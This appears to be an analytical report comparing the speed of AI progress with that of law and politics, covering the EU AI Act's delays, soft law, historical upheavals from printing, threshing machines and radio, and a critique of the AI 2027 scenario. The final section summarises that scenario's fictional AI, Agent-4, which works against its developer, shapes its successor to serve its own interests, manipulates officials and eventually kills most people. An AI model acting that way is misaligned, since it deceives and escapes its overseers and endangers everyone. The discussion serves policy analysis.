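These figures cover a narrow set of abilities. METR mostly uses software tasks because models can attempt them entirely on a computer, programs can check many of the answers, and METR can time skilled people on the same work. The AI Act covers a much wider range of systems, including programs that rank job applicants or help run medical devices. Such programs may be very different from coding agents, and there is no reason to think they improved 55-fold while the EU was negotiating.

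Law has no comparable unit either. Downes contrasts exponential change in technology with incremental change in law, but the EU went from having no AI Act in force to having one on 1 August 2024, which looks more like a jump. It is more useful to ask whether the Act's contents were out of date by then.

The slow procedure helped with general-purpose models. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within 250 days, the time it later took to amend the Act, the law would have been in force by the end of December 2021, 11 months before ChatGPT, with no chapter on general-purpose models. The EU could have added one later, but companies would already have spent money complying with the first version. Delay gave legislators time to learn what they were regulating, which eased the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new.

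### Procedure, standards and politics

The clearest example of delay caused by procedure is the 236 days between the December 2023 deal on the Act and its entry into force. Most of the bargaining was over, but Parliament and the Council still had to approve the text formally, sign it and publish it, and then wait 20 days.

The EU can complete the same steps much faster. The European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 19 November 2025. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, 81 days after the political deal. It was narrower than the original Act, so it needed less negotiation and checking. Legislators also had a deadline, because the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August.

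Technical standards caused a different kind of delay. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage its risks, for example, but the maker also needs to know what counts as managing them well enough. European standards bodies were supposed to spell that out, and a company that followed their standards could presume it was complying with the law. Marcelin and Killmayer report that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of 30 April 2025, but that the work was expected to run into 2026.

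The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the postponement of high-risk duties to late standards and guidance and to the late creation of national authorities to supervise AI. Writing a good technical standard for a new technology is hard, but choosing which agency will supervise AI requires no new science, and member states were supposed to have done it by August 2025.

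Even with both problems, postponement was a political choice. The EU could have let the duties begin on time and left companies to work out how to comply, which would have cost them more. Legislators decided that keeping the original dates wasn't worth the extra cost, and gave stand-alone systems 16 more months and AI inside regulated products 12 more.

The European Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and cut the regulatory burden, with estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million. It wanted to link the start of high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but don't guarantee that the standards will be ready.

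Legislators also planned the year without penalties for makers of general-purpose models, so it wasn't a case of regulators failing to keep up. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces the clause, which starts the makers' duties in August 2025 but excludes the article on fines from that start date.

Staffing is partly a political choice too. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The amendment calls for adequate staff and money for the AI Office, but governments and the Parliament still have to agree on the EU's budget.

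Legislators quickly added a new ban while they were postponing the high-risk duties. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its AI tool Grok, after sexually explicit manipulated images had appeared on the site. In May, the Council and Parliament agreed to ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban became law in July and applies from 2 December, less than a year after the investigation opened. It was narrow and this use of AI had few public defenders, which helps explain why it passed faster than Collingridge's reasoning would predict for a technology already in wide use.

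### Does existing law already cover AI?

Some legal scholars think the pacing problem looks worse than it is because people count only laws written for a new technology. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the general rules on fraud, negligence, contracts and crime already apply to AI. A court doesn't need a new statute to decide whether a chatbot's maker has published a damaging falsehood.

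Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that early laws about a particular technology become outdated and are hard to remove. For example, some American bills on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This threshold was meant to cover only the largest models, but it will cover many others as computing power grows. Such laws can also favour big companies. Dickinson's example is a Mississippi law that requires social networks to check their users' ages. Bluesky, a small network, then stopped operating in the state.

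The Grok investigation partly supports this argument. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened it under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, so officials could act months before the EU banned this use of AI. But they relied on a recent and detailed statute rather than the centuries-old general principles that Dickinson prefers, and legislators still thought an explicit ban was necessary.

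Ogburn's example of industrial accidents is a more serious problem for Dickinson. Judges applied general negligence law to factory machinery from the start and still reached bad results for half a century. Courts also usually act after someone has been hurt, which helps little if an AI system could cause a very large disaster. Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts are "imperfect, slow, and sometimes inconsistent", but think mistakes in a hasty statute are harder to correct.

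If legislators do act, Dickinson and Frazier want them to include a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless they renew it, and a sunrise clause, which delays its start until regulators are ready to apply it. The Commission's plan to link the start of duties for high-risk AI systems to the availability of standards was close to a sunrise clause.

### When is it worth waiting?

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A firm that could build a factory now or next year may do better to wait, because it might learn that nobody wants the product. Similarly, a regulator that waits can still use its authority later, when it knows more about which problems are real.

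An invented example shows what his argument depends on. Suppose a permanent rule would do society 10 units of harm, and there is a 50% chance that the technology it covers is harmful. The rule would prevent 30 units of harm if the technology is harmful, and none otherwise. Passing it now is worth 5 units on average (half of 30, minus 10). If the legislature waits, it avoids passing a useless rule, but a harmful technology does 5 units of harm a year in the meantime.

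| Time from waiting for evidence to having a law | Average value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | ½ × (30 − 5 − 10) = 7.5 | Wait |
| 3 years | ½ × (30 − 15 − 10) = 2.5 | Act now |

The main objection to Rinehart is therefore that waiting works best for people who can act quickly once they know enough, and the AI Act took more than three years to pass. Faster technology could further weaken the case for waiting if it does more damage each year, but it could also strengthen the case by making detailed rules go out of date sooner.

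Rinehart replies that American regulators already have many tools, including consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. This is a good answer when an agency already has the authority and staff to use them, but not when a legislature would first have to create the agency.

### Soft law and the missing standards

Soft law means rules and commitments that courts cannot directly enforce, such as codes of conduct, guidelines and private standards. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argues that soft law is quicker to write and easier to change than legislation. He recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only legislation could govern nanotechnology, and says the United States still had no law specific to it.

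Soft law can give people a strong reason to comply. Leading scientific journals, for instance, publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. But Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism for making sure they delivered what they promised. Marchant thinks soft law is still better than waiting for legislation that may never come.

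The AI Act also uses soft law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary code on how to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Soares reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta didn't sign. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act, so the code works better alongside the law than it would alone.

The Act's history also casts doubt on the claim that soft law is faster. Marchant counts private standards as soft law, and late standards helped to delay the Act's high-risk duties. The counterexample is imperfect because standards that help a company prove it is obeying the law need more care than a list of principles, but careful work takes time whether a parliament or a standards committee does it.

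### Slow law as a fact and a choice

The AI Act shows that law is slow partly by choice. Of the 2,416 days from the proposal to the first high-risk duties, the EU spent 1,198 passing the law. It planned another 731 for companies and authorities to prepare, and the 2026 amendment added the last 487.

Some of this delay was unavoidable because national governments and the Parliament had to agree on a broad law about a changing technology, and companies needed time to prepare. The 250-day amendment shows that the usual procedure can move much faster when the text is narrow and a deadline is close, but it doesn't follow that the EU could have passed the whole Act that quickly.

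The 487-day postponement was more clearly a choice, although late standards made it attractive. Legislators can also choose to make future changes quicker. Emborg describes a proposal to let the Commission add whole new areas to the high-risk list on its own, unless Parliament or the Council objected. She says this might somewhat reduce democratic legitimacy, but argues that democratic control would survive because Parliament and the Council could object to the Commission's changes or revoke them. She also points out that governments can narrow the gap by slowing the development or release of AI.

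The AI Act is therefore evidence that institutions can lag behind AI, but forecasters can't assume that other laws will take as long. A forecaster who expected every EU law on AI to take 1,198 days would have overestimated the time needed for the amendment by more than two and a half years. To predict how long the next law will take, the forecaster would also have to predict how much legislators will agree on and how urgent they will think it is.

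## Printing, threshing machines and radio: when technology unsettled politics

The EU adapted slowly to AI, but AI never threatened the EU's own institutions. Some earlier technologies also destabilized politics. Printing helped Protestant reformers break the Catholic Church's hold on much of northern Europe. Threshing machines helped cause the largest wave of unrest in English history, and radio helped the Nazis turn an elected government into a dictatorship.

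These technologies unsettled politics in different ways. Printing gave the Church's critics a new way to persuade people, and threshing machines took away farm workers' winter livelihoods. In Germany the state took control of radio, which people already listened to, so whoever ran the government decided what they heard. Economists have tried to measure how much each technology contributed, which is hard because all three upheavals also had other causes.

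### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg invented the European printing press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books. In 1517, Martin Luther published his Ninety-five Theses against abuses in the Church, and over the next three years his publications sold more than 300,000 copies.

A press mattered most to people who lived near it. Transporting books was expensive and there was no copyright, so texts spread mainly when local printers copied them. Reformers wrote pamphlets of about eight pages, short enough to hide and simple enough to read aloud to people who couldn't read. Priests who had read them preached the new ideas. In cities such as Strasbourg and Ulm, the council brought in more preachers who shared those ideas. Once a city turned Protestant, it generally abolished the clergy's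 privileges and then confiscated or destroyed the Church's wealth.

Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether cities with an early press were more likely to turn Protestant. He recorded which cities in western and central Europe had a press by 1500, and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. These presses predate Luther's theses by at least 17 years, so the Reformation cannot have attracted the printers.

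A common cause of both is harder to rule out. High literacy, for instance, probably attracted printers and may also have affected how people received Luther's ideas. Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, which must affect whether a city got a press but have no other influence on its religion. The first printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, and they kept the recipe for metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles. Rubin checked that distance from Mainz didn't predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself or had grown quickly in the 15th century. He also allowed for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli were based.

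A draft that Rubin dated May 2012 gives these estimates of how much a press raised the chance that a city was Protestant:

| Year | Without the instrument | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

In the published version, he puts the effect in 1600 at 29 points or more.

The main weakness is that the result depends heavily on the instrument. Without it, Rubin finds no clear effect in 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most. His explanation is plausible: the Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers, so presses often went to cities where the Church was strong, and this hid their effect. But if distance from Mainz influenced religion in some way he missed, the large estimates would be wrong. A footnote in the draft reports that another statistical method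 gives generally similar but weaker results, with a negative effect for 1600 that could be due to chance. The evidence that presses helped Protestantism spread early is therefore stronger than the evidence that they helped it survive or the evidence for the size of their effect.

A later study, *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2019), also finds that the press helped Protestantism spread, and that towns with mechanical clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. Rubin is an author of both studies, so they are only partly independent. *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a Naked Capitalism column on a separate study, reports that cities with more printing firms before the Reformation later produced more Protestant material; a city council could pressure one printer more easily than five competing ones.

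Printing alone didn't make a place Protestant. Italy took up the press quickly in the 1470s and stayed Catholic. Cologne, one of the leading German printing centres, also stayed Catholic. Rubin's estimates leave out countries such as Italy and Spain, where every city had the same religion, so they describe only places where either outcome was possible.

The Reformation began 67 years after the invention of the printing press, and nearly four decades after printing had become common across western Europe. It then spread quickly, and by 1530, 13 years after Luther's theses, about a third of German-speaking cities had adopted it. People in Nuremberg had been living with printed books for two generations when the city changed its religion within a few years.

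### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm workers lived through the Industrial Revolution, which Altman cites as evidence that people adapt quickly. Many of them earned up to half their winter income by threshing, which meant beating harvested grain with a flail to separate it from the husks. According to a policy brief quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), a machine could do in weeks what had kept workers busy for months, and the machines "arguably depressed" rural wages.

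In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to riot. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on the authorities. People called them the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on threatening letters to farmers. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements mentioning the machines, such as notices of farms for sale with one included, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, there were riots in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

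This comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on unrest. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared riots, or people in places with machines may have been angrier for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as those with none. Heavy soil didn't predict unrest in the decades before 1830, which suggests that wheat-growing areas weren't already more rebellious.

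Each recorded machine is associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots without the instrument, and 6.4 to 6.6 with it. The estimates differ partly because most farmers never advertised their machines, so those machines are missing from the data. Caprettini and Voth know of 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, and only 36 of these had a published advertisement mentioning one.

The study's main weakness is the poor record of machines, which leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so machines would account for about 7% of the unrest at 0.35 riots per machine, but for more riots than there were at 6.4. The larger estimate shouldn't be taken literally, though its wide margin of error includes more believable values. Wheat parishes may also have had a grievance specific to 1830, such as the bad harvest, which calm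 in earlier decades can't rule out.

In the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, probably because labourers there could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept cows and sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, because they couldn't use the soil instrument reliably on half the sample.

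The government sent in troops, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which were later commuted. Some farmers promised higher wages during the riots. Caprettini and Voth don't estimate whether pay stayed higher, so we can't tell from their study whether the labourers gained financially.

Political reform came sooner than Ogburn's example of workmen's compensation would suggest. In June 1832, less than two years after the first riot, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which redistributed seats and extended the vote to more middle-class men. Caprettini and Voth cite work by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the riots to this reform. But the political changes that soon followed the riots did not favour the rioters. Parliament made poor relief harsher in 1834, and most farm labourers gained the vote only in 1884.

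The unrest may also have slowed the technology. A 2017 version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. The abstract of the published article omits this finding, so it deserves less weight than the main result. If it is right, forecasts of fast technology need to account for this kind of feedback, in which people who lose their income to a machine make it expensive to own.

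The threshing machine was invented in 1786, and mass unrest followed 44 years later. For much of that time the machines were costly and unreliable. Adoption sped up after 1810, so the riots came closer to 20 years after serious use began.

### German radio before and after Hitler took control

German radio began in 1923 and at first broadcast mainly music, plays, lectures and sport. In 1929, when nationalists organized a referendum on rejecting the Treaty of Versailles, the government added political news that favoured its own side. It gave airtime to other parties but not to the Nazis or the Communists. On 30 January 1933, Hitler became chancellor and gained control of the radio, which began to broadcast Nazi propaganda. Germany held a parliamentary election five weeks later.

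In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues used these two changes to separate the effect of radio from other differences between places. They calculated signal strength in each locality from the transmitters' power and position and the terrain, and they had local subscription rates for 1931 to 1933. They compared how the Nazi vote changed from one election to the next in places with better and worse reception.

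While the government controlled the political news on radio, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with good reception. Once the Nazis controlled the broadcasts, their vote grew faster in those same areas. If the earlier difference had arisen only because people there disliked the Nazis more, it should have remained when the programmes changed. Adena and colleagues also found no effect of radio on political outcomes before it carried political news.

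They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, close behind the Social Democrats, who led with 24.5%. They also estimate that if radio broadcasts had stopped in January 1933, the Nazis would have won 41.0% that March instead of 43.9%. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the November 1932 election.

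These effects are modest compared with the party's overall rise. As Germany fell into the Great Depression, the Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, even though radio was working against the party. Hitler then became chancellor through negotiations among politicians, before he had access to the radio, which later helped him consolidate his power.

The evidence from the 1933 election is the weakest, because so much else changed in those five weeks. The government suspended most civil liberties after the Reichstag fire and arrested Communist leaders, and the Nazis attacked their opponents' meetings. If this intimidation was more effective in places with good reception, the estimate for radio would include some of its effect. The calculation also assumes that the Nazis would have campaigned the same way without radio, though they would probably have put more effort into rallies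 and newspapers.

After 1933, the Nazis controlled German radio, but their propaganda had opposite effects in different places. It increased denunciations of Jews and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper in places with a history of antisemitism, which the researchers measured partly by whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death. Where there was little such history, it reduced both. Adena and colleagues conclude that radio changed some people's minds, in both directions, and did more than show listeners that the authorities would tolerate persecution.

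Ten years passed between the first broadcasts and the dictatorship, but only five weeks between the change of control and a measurable effect on votes. People who had bought a radio for the concerts could hear Hitler on the same set.

### Were these cases chosen because politics broke?

All three episodes appear here because they ended in upheaval, so they are a poor guide to how often new technology leads to it. Many other inventions may have spread without disturbing any government. Caprettini and Voth say that unrest caused by technological unemployment has so far been "a rare event", though they add that "such tranquility is not inevitable".

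The objection is weaker against the studies themselves, because they include places where the upheaval didn't happen. Rubin compares cities with and without presses, and many of those cities stayed Catholic. Most parishes in the Swing study had no riots. If the instrumental variables are valid, the estimates show that technology contributed to these upheavals, even if the upheavals were unusual.

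Long delays make the selection problem worse. If a delay of 67 years still counts, almost any invention can be paired with an upheaval, since few countries go that long without a political crisis. To count fairly, a historian would start from a list of technologies drawn up without regard to politics, such as the 15 whose spread Comin and Hobijn measured, and check whether upheaval was more common where each one arrived early. Electric motors, for example, would probably add little support for the idea that technology unsettles politics.

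The mobile phone is a useful test of whether fast technology unsettles politics, because it spread faster than printing or threshing machines did. Within about two decades it went from a luxury to something most adults in the world used. Enthusiasts expected political upheaval, and Manacorda and Tesei's *Liberation Technology* describes hopes that digital communication would help the oppressed around the world. Phones did play a part in some uprisings, including those in the Arab world in 2011. But most countries kept the same constitution and many of the same parties, and nothing on the scale of the Reformation followed.

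Manacorda and Tesei matched maps of phone coverage across all of Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of where protests took place and survey data on who took part. Coverage increased mass protest, but only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking time off to march. The effect was, if anything, larger when they used an instrumental variable, according to a working-paper version of *Liberation Technology*.

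People with phones responded more strongly to bad economic news, which Manacorda and Tesei attribute to better information. Phone owners were also more likely to join a protest when their neighbours did, which suggests that phones helped them coordinate. In good economic years, phones had little effect on protest.

This fits the other episodes, in which the technology acted on a grievance that already existed. Hostility to the papacy was widespread in northern Europe before Luther, English labourers had already lost their common land, and Germany was in a depression. But the threshing machine also created a new grievance. It raised productivity per worker at least fivefold, and the workers it replaced got poorer. An economy can therefore grow while a large group within it suffers the kind of downturn in which Manacorda and Tesei found that phones led people to protest.

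The phone is an imperfect comparison for AI because it made communication cheaper but didn't do most people's jobs. It is a fair test of whether a new means of persuasion or coordination is enough to unsettle politics, and in most countries it wasn't. But we can't learn from it what happens when a technology also removes the main income of a large part of the workforce.

### How long does politics keep its usual pace?

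In all three upheavals, there was a long quiet period before politics changed quickly.

| Technology | First use | Upheaval | Years between | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | About 1450 | Reformation, from 1517 | 67 | A third of German-speaking cities had turned Protestant by 1530 |
| Threshing machine | 1786 | Swing riots, from 1830 | 44 | Parliament reformed elections within two years |
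| Radio | 1923 | Nazi dictatorship, 1933 | 10 | The Nazis had outlawed every other party within six months |

The delays get shorter, but three hand-picked cases can't establish a trend. Radio also affected politics in a different way from the other two, since a government can take over a broadcaster in a day.

Someone who forecast politics as usual would have been right about printing, threshing machines and radio for the first years after each was invented. Across a wider range of technologies, including the phone, that forecast would usually have been right for much longer. This history supports the claim that technology changes fast and politics slowly, and it is more evidence than Altman's or OpenAI's essays offer.

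The support is weaker for a technology that people adopt quickly. Part of the delay in the table came from building presses and making threshing machines cheap and reliable. New AI products reach the public almost at once, so persuasion through AI could affect politics without decades of delay. Lost livelihoods would probably take longer, because employers would first have to reorganize work. A forecaster could reasonably expect AI to affect election campaigns well before it causes mass unemployment.

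Capture by the state could be the fastest of all. If most people already get news and advice from a few AI systems, a government that gained control of those systems could change what they hear within days. The German results suggest that this would shift some opinions by a few percentage points, which can be enough to decide a close election, and would backfire among people who already distrusted the message.

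German history also shows that fixed terms of office, the best mechanism for slow politics, slow change only while governments respect them. In March 1933, less than two months after Hitler's appointment, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws by decree. Elections after that no longer gave voters a choice. An author who relies on the electoral calendar to keep politics slow is assuming that nobody will manage to set it aside.

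Governments can reduce the risk of unrest over lost jobs. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, because they let society become more productive without some people losing too much. England had a welfare system in 1830, the Poor Laws, but it was already under strain when the threshing machines spread.

Caprettini and Voth contrast the threshing machine with more recent technologies, which replaced smaller groups of workers, such as telephone operators, more gradually and often created skilled jobs elsewhere. If AI does the same, the precedents that caused little unrest are the better guide. If it replaces much of the workforce within a few years, displaced workers may have nowhere like the manufacturing towns where some English labourers could find other work.

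## AI 2027: a scenario in which governments move within months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a government responding to AI within months. By contrast, decades passed between the invention of the printing press or the threshing machine and the upheavals they helped cause. In the scenario, AI improves from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. The White House gets a briefing on a dangerous new model in February 2027, and by October the White House is helping to run the company that built the model.

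Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote the scenario with Lifland, two other researchers and the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the prose livelier. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people. They say their goal is "predictive accuracy". They hope the events don't happen, and they deny trying to write a self-fulfilling prophecy.

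### AI that does AI research

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier on the rate of progress in algorithms. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of this progress every month. The multiplier rises from 3 in January 2027 to 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up AI progress as a whole about fivefold.

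By March, OpenBrain's model Agent-3 can do all the company's coding. In September, its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. This progress has to wait for computers to run experiments, but not for the cell cultures and drug trials that limit the pace of biology in Amodei's forecast.

AI 2027 says its forecast gets much less certain after 2026, and that its 2027 leap could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. A later note says that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year when the scenario was published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

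### How the White House gets inside the company

| Date in the scenario | Political step | What makes it quick |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI companies' research | One leader decides, for fear of falling behind |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2; the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team | Military fear; the President needs no vote |
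| May 2027 | Everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance within two months | A defence contract |
| August 2027 | The White House tightens chip export rules, wiretaps OpenBrain staff and plans strikes on Chinese data centres | Fear of losing to China |
| October 2027 | Government officials join an Oversight Committee that helps manage OpenBrain | A leak to the *New York Times*; an amended contract |

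Even the executive branch starts slowly. In 2026, procurement rules delay the Defense Department's work with OpenBrain. When officials learn in February 2027 how well Agent-2 can hack, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The President still rejects nationalization because his advisers think it would ruin a valuable industry, but he becomes more forceful after China steals Agent-2.

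The government can move so fast in large part because it gains most of its control through contracts. The AI Act took more than three years to become law, but the White House creates the Oversight Committee by amending an agreement that OpenBrain signed the year before. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that they aren't at all confident about the type of contract and chose one to be specific.

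Secrecy also helps the government move quickly. In January 2027, about 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, and all of them work for the White House or executive agencies. Members of Congress haven't heard of the model, so they can't legislate about it. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain decides that only external deployment counts, so the institute doesn't see the models used inside the company.

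### What voters, Congress and the courts do

In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and returns to the race with China. Rival companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but OpenBrain already has the President's support.

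Public anger matters most in October, after somebody leaks an internal memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The pressure helps create the Oversight Committee, but voters don't choose its members and Congress doesn't control it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain because these institutions are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop". Another reason is that most people, including politicians, keep underestimating AI, partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. The footnotes cite Amodei's wish to avoid "sci-fi baggage", and the authors expect important people to talk the same way even after his country of geniuses exists.

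Courts play little part in the scenario, largely because nobody sues. In one ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to transfer most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain. AI 2027 acknowledges that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, but in the scenario they accept token payments and places in the new structure. A lawsuit from even one of them might stretch the process from months to years.

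Families barely appear in AI 2027. In July 2027, 10% of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI a close friend. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen only 1% in a year. So life for most households still changes more slowly than the technology, while a few dozen officials and company staff live through something like a wartime emergency.

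### Two endings, decided by ten people

The Oversight Committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the future of humanity depends on how two members vote.

If OpenBrain continues, it makes quick fixes that hide the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins over politicians and generals by giving them excellent advice. China's leader offers major concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but the President sides with OpenBrain. By 2029, leaders still go to work, but AI makes the decisions that matter. In 2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

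If the committee slows down, researchers shut Agent-4 down and build safer models whose reasoning they can read. Congress approves a few payments for displaced workers. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, between the presidential primaries and the November election, which still takes place on time. The Vice President, who was far behind in March, wins easily after a peace deal with China.

Slow institutions such as Congress and the courts have more influence in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* than their actions suggest. The Oversight Committee could let only one candidate use its AI, the best campaign adviser in history. It instead gives both main parties equal access, partly because members fear whistleblowers and expect Congress, the courts and the public to object if the committee picks the winner. But when the opposition candidate says Congress should control the AI, the Vice President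 replies that Congress "would be much too slow", and most of the public accepts this.

Life changes quickly after the election. By 2029 there are flying cars, cures for many diseases and a generous basic income, and people respond by shopping, turning to religion or rejecting consumerism. AI 2027 predicts much more dramatic changes by about 2035.

### The grades so far

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. Across the quantities it could measure, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of a set of software problems by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The estimated speedup of AI research, which drives the scenario, was behind the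 forecast, mainly because *AI 2027* had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up that research in early 2025.

The 65% figure is an average by category, which the authors preferred because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%. In a preliminary update in July 2026, they put the pace at about 75%.

Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, including the prediction that AI assistants would impress people in demonstrations but struggle to win many users. But AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a lead of 3 to 9 months over its competitors, and the AI Futures Project now estimates the real lead among American companies at 0 to 2 months. This miss matters politically because a president can't control the most advanced AI through one contract if several companies have it.

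The grades cover almost no other political predictions, because the chapters on 2025 contain hardly any. Kokotajlo's earlier record on the subject is mixed. A scenario he wrote in 2021 correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports, but one of AI 2027's authors has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

A slower pace would also change the politics, because election dates are fixed. The leak comes in October 2027, 30 months after the scenario's publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would come after 40 months, in August 2028, in the middle of a presidential campaign. At 65%, it would come in February 2029, just after the next president takes office. A new administration might still be appointing its staff when it had to decide about Agent-4.

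### Criticism of the political story

A story with this many steps is unlikely to happen as written. If ten steps each had an 80% chance, given the ones before, the whole sequence would have about an 11% chance. Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working through a specific possibility in detail is still useful. *AI 2027* also invited readers to write alternative branches.

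AI 2027's own blog published an alternative scenario without a dominant company. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, Veld (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind and doubts that it could shut down Agent-4 as easily as it does in AI 2027. A reader pointed out that Veld also assumes a competent American government. AI 2027 needs some of that competence too, since its officials speed up security clearances for thousands of staff, keep secrets for months and catch the last Chinese spy.

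Some critics reject the scenario's technical forecast and so don't address its politics. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that AI won't be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027 and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. Without a dangerous model, the White House would have no reason to take over part of an AI company. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed makes this forecast look less likely to hold than it did in 2025, but the end of 2027 is still more than a year away.

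In July 2026, the team behind *AI 2027* proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China, followed by a cautious decade of safety research. In *AI 2027*, Chinese approaches about arms control produce no agreement in August, and talks in December also fail because neither side wants to be seen as giving in. One reader called the new plan a wish-list because it needs a president with firm support from one party and some trust from the other. The team can answer that it never presented the first scenario as a recommendation and said at the time that its advice would be quite different. The two positions are consistent, but the team is now recommending something it had expected governments to fail at.

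Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*. If officials act on its warning, that could make the scenario less accurate.

### The scenario and the four tests

AI 2027 explains why most of the slow institutions are slow. Calling Congress "too slow" only restates the claim, but secrecy would keep legislators from acting, and the election has a fixed date. The courts stay calm only because chief executives choose not to sue. AI 2027 gives no explanation for families and doesn't say whether the omission of family life is deliberate.

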